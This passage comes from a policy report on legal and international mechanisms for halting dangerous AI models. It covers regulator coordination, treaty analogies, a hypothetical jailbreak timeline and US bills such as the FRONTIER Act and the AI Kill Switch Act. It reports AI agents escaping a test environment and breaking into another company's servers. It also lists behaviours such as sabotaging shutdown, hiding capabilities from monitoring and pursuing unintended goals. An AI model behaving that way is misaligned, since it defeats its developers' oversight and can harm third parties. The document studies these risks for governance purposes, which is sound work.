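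European officials had much less to work with. Most of the continent's regulators had not been able to test the model by mid-April, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). The head of the European Banking Authority said its response was "a process that is starting". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said everyone wanted a framework for such cases but she didn't think one existed.

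The international response went through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It was still gathering information from its members on 20 April, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked Anthropic to brief G20 finance ministries and central banks. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* reported that the company was still preparing that briefing on 18 May, 41 days after Bessent's meeting with the banks.

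On the same day, G7 financial authorities finished an exercise that simulated a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). They had held a similar one in 2024, so they had at least practised communicating in a crisis. But progress on AI remained slow. At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board (2026) was still "looking at what steps it can take". G7 finance ministers agreed in October to hold drills on AI risks, but officials had announced no date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

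This was a fairly easy test because Anthropic had kept the model off the market, so nobody had to decide within hours whether to cut off millions of users. The authorities were also unusually well connected, since central bankers have long managed crises together. Hospital regulators, who have no equivalent of the FSB, would probably have taken longer to find the right people in other countries.

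### Two treaties built for emergencies

Governments have written firmer rules for nuclear accidents and epidemics. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident almost three days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Health Regulations, which date from 1969, took their present form in 2005 after the SARS epidemic.

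| | Nuclear convention | International Health Regulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a country must report | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter to another country's safety | An event that may be a public-health emergency of international concern |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify |
| Who receives the report | Countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
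| Contact points | Available continuously | Available at all times |
| If a country says nothing | No deadline for answering questions | The WHO can ask about unofficial reports, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours |
| Power to order measures | None | None, since the WHO only makes recommendations |

Neither treaty has made governments reliably open. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source.

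The health rules have a similar record. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about pneumonia cases in Wuhan that it had learned of from public reports. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. Countries that report promptly can suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. A government that reported a dangerous model made by one of its companies might fear the same treatment.

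The treaties still have advantages that AI regulators lack. Every government knows whom to contact at any hour, and a country that stays silent breaks a clear rule. Other countries can also detect some dangers themselves, because fallout and infected travellers cross borders. Similarly, foreign testers can try a jailbreak on a public model, but they can't examine a model that a company uses only internally. They would depend on the company or its government to report the danger.

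### A dangerous hosted model on a Friday evening

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that lets people with no technical training break into ordinary company networks. The timetable below rests on these assumptions:

- The model is hosted, and its provider is an American company with its main EU establishment in Ireland.
- The researcher tells the provider and the US testing body CAISI at 6 pm on Friday in Washington, which is midnight in Brussels.
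- The jailbreak is easy to reproduce, and nobody has used it to cause harm yet.
- No personal data has leaked.

| Hours after the report | Time in Brussels | Earliest plausible step | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Saturday, 2 am | The provider confirms the jailbreak and decides to stop the model | Assumes that staff are on call |
| 7 | Saturday, 7 am | The provider and its cloud partners have cut off all users | Anthropic's shutdown in June took just over four and a half hours |
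| 12 | Saturday, noon | Indonesia blocks the provider's website | Assumes the ministry hears of the danger and its four-hour limit for urgent cases applies |
| 24 | Sunday, midnight | The US Commerce Department sends an "is informed" letter | In June it did so about a day after Amazon's report |
| 29 | Sunday, 5 am | Users lose access, if the provider has waited for the letter | Same shutdown time as in June |
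| 57 | Monday, 9 am | The AI Office starts work | Assumes it has nobody on duty at the weekend |
| 105 | Wednesday, 9 am | The European Commission orders an interim measure | Assumes two days to find a likely breach of the AI Act |

The table omits EU privacy regulators because they could do nothing on these facts. If the jailbreak also exposed users' conversations, Italy's Garante could use the urgency procedure to halt the processing in Italy on Saturday. A Europe-wide order might follow about four weeks later.

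A cooperative provider would therefore have solved most of the problem by early morning in Brussels. International diplomacy would take up almost none of the seven hours. The provider would need staff who can reproduce the jailbreak, someone with authority to stop the model, and cloud companies that answer at night. The researcher would also need to write to the right address. Services Australia took about 36 hours to find OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, and a similar delay here would last until noon on Sunday.

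If the provider disputed the danger, the outcome would depend on the US government. An "is informed" letter would be as legally doubtful as it was in June, but the provider would probably switch off the model for everyone, as Anthropic did.

In the worst case, neither the provider nor its government wants to act. Indonesia could block the website, but people could still reach the model through other companies' products or a VPN. The Commission could issue its interim order on Wednesday, but if the provider ignored it, the Commission would have to give it at least 21 days to reply before imposing a fine. By then, people could have been using the jailbreak for almost a month, even though Europe would have acted quickly by its own standards.

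Regulators abroad might also not know what was happening. The White House expects companies to disclose incidents immediately, but that does not oblige American officials to tell regulators in Brussels or Jakarta. The provider would have no clear duty to tell the AI Office until after something like an attack on a power company. If that happened on Sunday, a provider that had signed the Code of Practice would have until Tuesday to report it.

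Foreign governments would still need the details after the provider switched the model off. Anyone who used the jailbreak in the first few hours could have saved the attack code, so hospitals and banks would need to know which software to repair. The cybersecurity teams could pass on that information at night if the United States was willing to share it.

### The same weekend with an open-weight model

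Now suppose a French company published the model's weights a week earlier, and thousands of people have downloaded them. The researcher again makes the report at midnight in Brussels. The company could close its own chatbot and, if the hosting site had staff on duty, have the official download removed by Saturday morning. This would slow new users but might also draw attention to copies that others had already posted.

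Few of the powers in the first timetable would help much:

- The Commerce Department could send letters, but US export rules generally don't cover information that somebody has already published.
- Indonesia could block the hosting site, which would also cut off people using thousands of unrelated models, and copies already in the country would keep working.
- The Commission could order the company on Wednesday to keep the model off the market, several days after the company had stopped offering it.
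- A privacy regulator would still need a breach involving personal data.

A fast warning would matter more here than in the first case, because protecting the likely victims would be the main thing left to do. Software companies could release fixes, and banks could look for signs of the new attacks. One advantage of an open-weight model in an emergency is that any government with enough computing power can test it without relying on another government's assessment of the danger.

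### Coordinated pausing by companies

A halt on one model achieves little if rival models have the same ability, as Anthropic argued in June. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for this problem, although they were thinking mainly of research and development:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it.
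3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the capability and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The companies could do this voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to do it. They could also let one auditor test all their models and promise to pause if any model failed. In the strictest version, the law would require the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett considered the idea promising but warned that it might break antitrust law.

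That objection is serious in the United States, where an agreement between competitors to withhold a product can be illegal even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. EU competition law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, but companies have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies, which would be difficult to do in a couple of days.

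Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to sharing a warning. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if it was properly designed. After a warning, each company could test its own model and decide independently whether to stop. That could be enough for the first few days. A longer pause would be harder to sustain without a legal order, since every company would worry about losing customers to a rival that kept its model running.

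Companies have found even smaller steps than a joint pause difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A joint pause would also need Chinese developers to take part, at least if their models had the same skill. It would also remove the replacements that customers rely on when one model goes offline. A hospital can plan for the loss of Fable 5 by testing GPT-5.5, but that plan fails if both companies suspend their models at the same time.

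### Whether informal cooperation is enough

The argument for relying on telephone calls is that only a handful of companies make the most capable hosted models, and officials in Washington can reach their chief executives within hours, as they did in April and June. A treaty might take years to negotiate and would probably still leave the decision to suspend a model to the provider or its home government. Companies also have their own reasons to stop a model that could make them responsible for a disaster.

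On 9 November, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among ten companies that signed a declaration in Paris with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms. The talks also backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

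The first signatories of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) did not include Google, any Chinese developer, or the American, British or Chinese governments. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration provides for publishing "non-sensitive findings", so it does little to help an official who needs to send another government a working jailbreak.

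Secrecy has already been an obstacle, since the June letter to Anthropic did not describe the danger. Officials may have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But a foreign regulator who is asked to trust Washington without being told what the danger is can't tell a real emergency from a trade dispute.

Rivalry between countries makes a fast response harder to coordinate. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI only in September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. If a Chinese laboratory found that its public model could disable power stations, it would have no tested channel for warning American regulators, and it might also hesitate to admit how capable the model was.

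The most serious weakness is dependence on one government. Most of the leading hosted models come from American companies, so the US government can halt them, leave them running or decide who hears about the danger. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, adds that governments risk having to rely for evidence on the companies they want to regulate. A European authority that doubted both the provider and the US government would have to run its own tests on the public model, and its own law would probably not let it act before the middle of the following week.

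The informal system therefore seems adequate for a hosted model when the provider agrees that there is a problem. It might also work, though less predictably, when only the provider's government agrees. It offers little protection if both refuse to act. If the model is open-weight, copies already released could not be retrieved even if everyone agreed.

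## Proposals for purpose-built emergency powers

To halt a dangerous AI model today, US officials would again have to rely on export law or another power that Congress wrote for a different purpose. Since July 2026, members of Congress and the governor of California have proposed powers designed specifically for halting AI models, but none of the proposals is law. They differ most on whether officials may act before anyone is harmed and how soon a company can go to court.

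### The proposals and their status

Two bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

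*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revision with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

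California's plan is at an earlier stage. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. The full report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, also recommends shortening the deadline for most incident reports to 48 hours, from 15 days under current state law.

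| Proposal | Sponsors | Power to halt a model | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict it for up to 45 days, then for 90 days at a time | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security Secretary may restrict it or shut it down after an incident | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
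| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Commerce Department may block dangerous models | Revised text published, with no Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Commerce Department must approve a model before release and may block it | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Commerce Secretary may block a release or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft |
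| AI Regulator Act | Bennet (D), Welch (D) | A pause of up to six months | Not passed |
| California recommendations | Governor Newsom (D) | State may order an immediate shutdown | Published on 18 November |

On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Congress has written AI bills faster than it has voted on them. Obernolte and Trahan turned a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

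Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar about letting the federal government block a model's release. The company could challenge the block in federal court. The senators' draft would also override state AI laws. They had published no text by mid-September.

Other senators want to control models before anyone can use them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett,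 2026). An emergency power would still be needed under either approach, because people may discover a danger only after a model has passed its tests.

### Two bills compared

The two July bills show how differently Congress could design the same power.

| Design choice | FRONTIER Act, July version | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already occurred |
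| Evidence | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | The Secretary's determination that the incident occurred |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, who must consult a new under secretary for AI security | Homeland Security Secretary, who must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Courts | Review only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Review after any order, if the company files within 60 days |
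| Length | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Lifting | Required once the company meets the conditions in the order | No rule |
| Publication | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions | Report to Congress, but no duty to publish |
| Foreign regulators | No duty to tell them | No duty to tell them |
| Protection against misuse | Officials may not use other federal powers for the same purpose | Action must be proportionate to the incident |
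| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |

### A danger or an incident

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a present or impending risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The bill sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

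The risk must also come from one of three kinds of behaviour: helping someone with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that is not otherwise publicly available; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of the model's developer or user. The Secretary would not have to wait for harm to occur before acting if, for example, a tester found that a model could guide amateurs through making a nerve agent.

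The AI Kill Switch Act requires a "covered incident", which must take place outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

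This list suits an agent that has escaped from its operator, but it works badly for a model that does what a malicious user asks, because officials might have to wait for deaths or very large losses before acting.

A company could also fairly object that the triggers are vague. The fourth kind of incident has no minimum harm, so read literally, it could cover a shopping agent that ignores its instructions and orders the wrong printer. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, and shutting down a whole model over a printer would be hard to justify. But a threshold in the definition would be better than leaving the company to argue about proportionality after it has switched the model off.

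"Impending" in the FRONTIER Act is also vague. To make it more precise, the bill requires a technical assessment before a final order if the Commerce Secretary has published relevant test methods. It requires no such assessment during the first 45 days. This is a sensible compromise for a real emergency, but officials could end up acting on their weakest evidence when a halt does the most damage to customers.

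### The judge's role

Neither July bill requires officials to ask a judge before issuing an order, whereas Ireland's data-protection authority went to a judge first in its case against X. Even a few days in court may be too long when a jailbreak is spreading online, so it matters more how soon a judge can review the order afterwards.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company could wait more than a month for a decision on its challenge to an order. It would have ten days to ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but could choose the hearing officer. Courts normally could not review the order until the Secretary made it final.

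The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies less opportunity to be heard but faster access to a judge. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request would fail if Homeland Security did not answer within five days. It could also go immediately to the federal appeals court in Washington. Under either bill, the order would stay in force during the challenge unless a court or the department decided otherwise.

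American courts let governments act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue later. That case is a reasonable answer to the objection that an immediate halt denies a company due process. The answer gets weaker the longer the company has to wait for a hearing, particularly since experts may disagree far more about the danger of a jailbreak than about whether poultry has spoiled.

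Free speech is a harder objection. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified restraining them. If a model's answers count as protected speech, its provider or users could argue that a shutdown silences speech in advance. The government would reply that it was restricting a dangerous tool, not an opinion. The law is unsettled, but an order that blocked only help with hacking would be much easier to defend than one that also blocked help with writing poems.

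The July FRONTIER Act allows immediate lawsuits claiming that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but that exception may not cover a claim that a particular order violated the First Amendment. A better rule would let the Secretary act at once but require a judge to review the evidence within about a week.

### How a halt would end

If an emergency order has no end date, a company has little reason to expect that it can deploy its model again, even after repairing it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets neither a time limit nor conditions for lifting an order, so the company would have to persuade Homeland Security or win in court. The AI Regulator Act would limit a pause to six months, but that is a very long time for a frontier model, and Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

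The July FRONTIER Act is much better on this point. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The company could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. To renew a final order after 90 days, the Secretary would have to make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A company could not escape such an order by renaming the model or making small changes to it, because the order would normally cover modified versions and later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's answers. It could also stop the company's internal use of the model, which an order against a public chatbot would not cover. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so someone independently running a downloaded open-weight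 copy could continue to do so.

### Informing the public and other governments

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would send Congress a copy of each order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish any final order and any decision to lift the halt, but not a provisional order. Officials could redact details that would help attackers, but would have to explain the redactions.

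The AI Kill Switch Act would require the provider, as far as practicable, to tell operators and users about an order and its possible effects on them. The provider might therefore notify a hospital in Lyon while French regulators learned of the halt from the news.

Neither bill would have solved the allies' problem in June, when they lost access to a model without learning why. The simplest improvement would be to send the order to trusted foreign regulators at the same time as it goes to Congress, with a confidential description of the danger. The regulators could then decide whether similar models in their own countries needed attention, but they would have no veto over the order.

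### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

If the July version had been in force on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could probably still have halted Fable 5, because he would have needed only a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The halt would have differed from the real one in several ways.

Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", so Anthropic would have known from the first evening what it had to repair. Anthropic would also have had a defence in the law itself, because it could have argued that Amazon's jailbreak gave people no help that was "not otherwise publicly available", since other models could find the same flaws.

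The order could have covered everyone who used Fable 5 for hacking, regardless of nationality. Anthropic might then have kept the model running for other work if it could reliably block the dangerous requests. Lutnick would have needed a separate reason to restrict Mythos 5.

| Date | What the bill would have required |
| --- | --- |
| 12 June | Provisional order takes effect when the department serves it on Anthropic |
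| 15 June | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 26 June | Deadline for answering Anthropic, if it applied on the first day to have the order lifted |
| 12 July | Deadline for deciding Anthropic's case, if it asked for a hearing on the first day |
| 27 July | Latest date on which the provisional order could expire |

The actual controls ended on 30 June, so the department could have lifted a provisional order before finishing the hearing, and a judge would probably never have reviewed it. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, would have had less chance of getting a court to intervene than under existing law. But the Secretary would have had to publish the decision to lift the order, with reasons, and the public might have learned what the government thought the danger was.

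The bill would also have given Anthropic some protection if officials were using safety as a pretext to punish it. It would have barred federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official had tried, Anthropic could have sued immediately to have the action declared unenforceable.

Lutnick might have avoided this by sending the same letter about foreign military intelligence and arguing that he was enforcing export law, not responding to a catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have replied that the jailbreak was a substantial part of his reason, and officials' public statements would have helped its case. Congress could prevent this by applying the rule to every emergency halt of a model on safety or security grounds, whatever the official's stated reason.

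### June 2026 under the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would probably have given Homeland Security no power over Fable 5. Nobody had been hurt, and Amazon's researchers seem to have found the jailbreak through the kind of testing that the bill excludes. Officials could have argued that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but they would still have needed an example of this from outside a test.

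Officials might also have had trouble with the bill's revenue threshold. The bill covers a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Officials would surely have read "such technology" to include Anthropic's earlier models, but the company could have disputed that reading.

Lieu and Moran's bill doesn't stop departments other than DHS from using other laws, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter had it been in force. This is surprising, because Lieu and Moran pointed to the events of 12 June when they introduced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

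The AI Kill Switch Act would have been more useful against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents were pursuing goals OpenAI did not intend and had left the test environment. OpenAI might have claimed the exemption for structured testing, though it would have been hard to argue that another company's servers were part of a test. An order could have required OpenAI to stop the agents and preserve the model's weights and records for investigators. The order could not have helped during the four days before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

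### Customers, state powers and hidden problems

Neither July bill fully addresses the objection that a shutdown could hurt people who depend on a model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules for shutdown systems. It would also consider whether to require plans for moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier model. The July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary exempt particular users, such as hospitals, but doesn't require anyone to weigh the harm to them before ordering a halt. Congress could easily combine the two approaches.

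California's plan raises a further problem because one state could stop a service that people use everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, so state officials could put real pressure on them. A Californian emergency order might cut off access for a clinic in Ohio or a bank in Osaka, whose users have no vote in California.

California's best reply is that the federal government did the same to the rest of the world in June. California could also limit an order to users in the state, though that would do little about hackers elsewhere. The US Constitution restricts state laws that burden trade with other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. That law governed sales within California, so the ruling offers only limited support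 for a worldwide shutdown.

Federal law could settle whether states may order emergency shutdowns, but the bills mostly leave the question open. The July FRONTIER Act would block new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, a list that does not include emergency shutdowns. Its ban on using other powers applies only to federal officials. The Act's revised version and the other two recent bills would leave stronger state laws in place. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". California could then order a provider to stop a model that federal officials considered safe.

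Companies may also search less thoroughly for dangers, or disclose less about them, if a bad result could take their best product offline. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by excluding structured tests and by having Homeland Security take voluntary disclosure into account when it sets a fine. However, because of the exclusion for tests, the Act would probably not have covered the jailbreak in June.

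The July FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. The developer could not keep such a finding to itself, but it would choose and pay the organisation that made it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

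### What providers have asked for

Anthropic, the only provider to have undergone such a halt in the United States, has called for a statutory process. The July FRONTIER Act would give it much of what it lacked in June, particularly written reasons and conditions for restoring its model. Anthropic's planned scale for rating jailbreaks could become one of the test methods the Secretary relies on, though officials should check it carefully first.

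OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June 2026, which puts more emphasis on checks before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these checks would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. The blueprint relies on private assessors, but the government might be able to do the work faster and more independently because there are about five frontier laboratories. OpenAI also accepts that developers should have no blanket protection from liability for severe harms, but it leaves the details to others.

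Both companies would benefit from clearer rules, so their support does not prove that a particular bill is strict enough. Pre-release checks would also have been of limited use in June, because officials had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its launch.
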